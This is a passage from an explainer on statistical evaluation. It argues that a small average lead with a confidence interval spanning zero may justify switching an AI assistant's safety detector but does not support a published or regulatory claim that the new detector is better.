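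Both conditions often hold for safety detectors. Switching takes engineers' time, and the old detector has a record in real use that the new one lacks. If a single missed message could be catastrophic, a 16% chance that the candidate is worse may be too high. The average also has to reflect the buyer's own messages. In Oh's example, someone picks a model for chemistry tutoring by its average over 57 subjects, then finds that it is weak at chemistry.

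Oh accepts that average scores help people find good models, but denies that they justify a claim of superiority. The difference is who relies on the result. A company that chooses a detector knows its own costs, bears most of the consequences and can switch back. A published claim that one detector "beats" another reaches readers with different messages and costs, who may cite it for years without seeing the interval. The airline could act on its 1-point lead and still write, "We switched to the new detector, which caught 1 point more in our test (95% interval -1 to +3). The test did not show that it is better." If the airline tells a regulator that the switch made its assistant safer, it is claiming superiority, and an 84% probability is not enough to support that.
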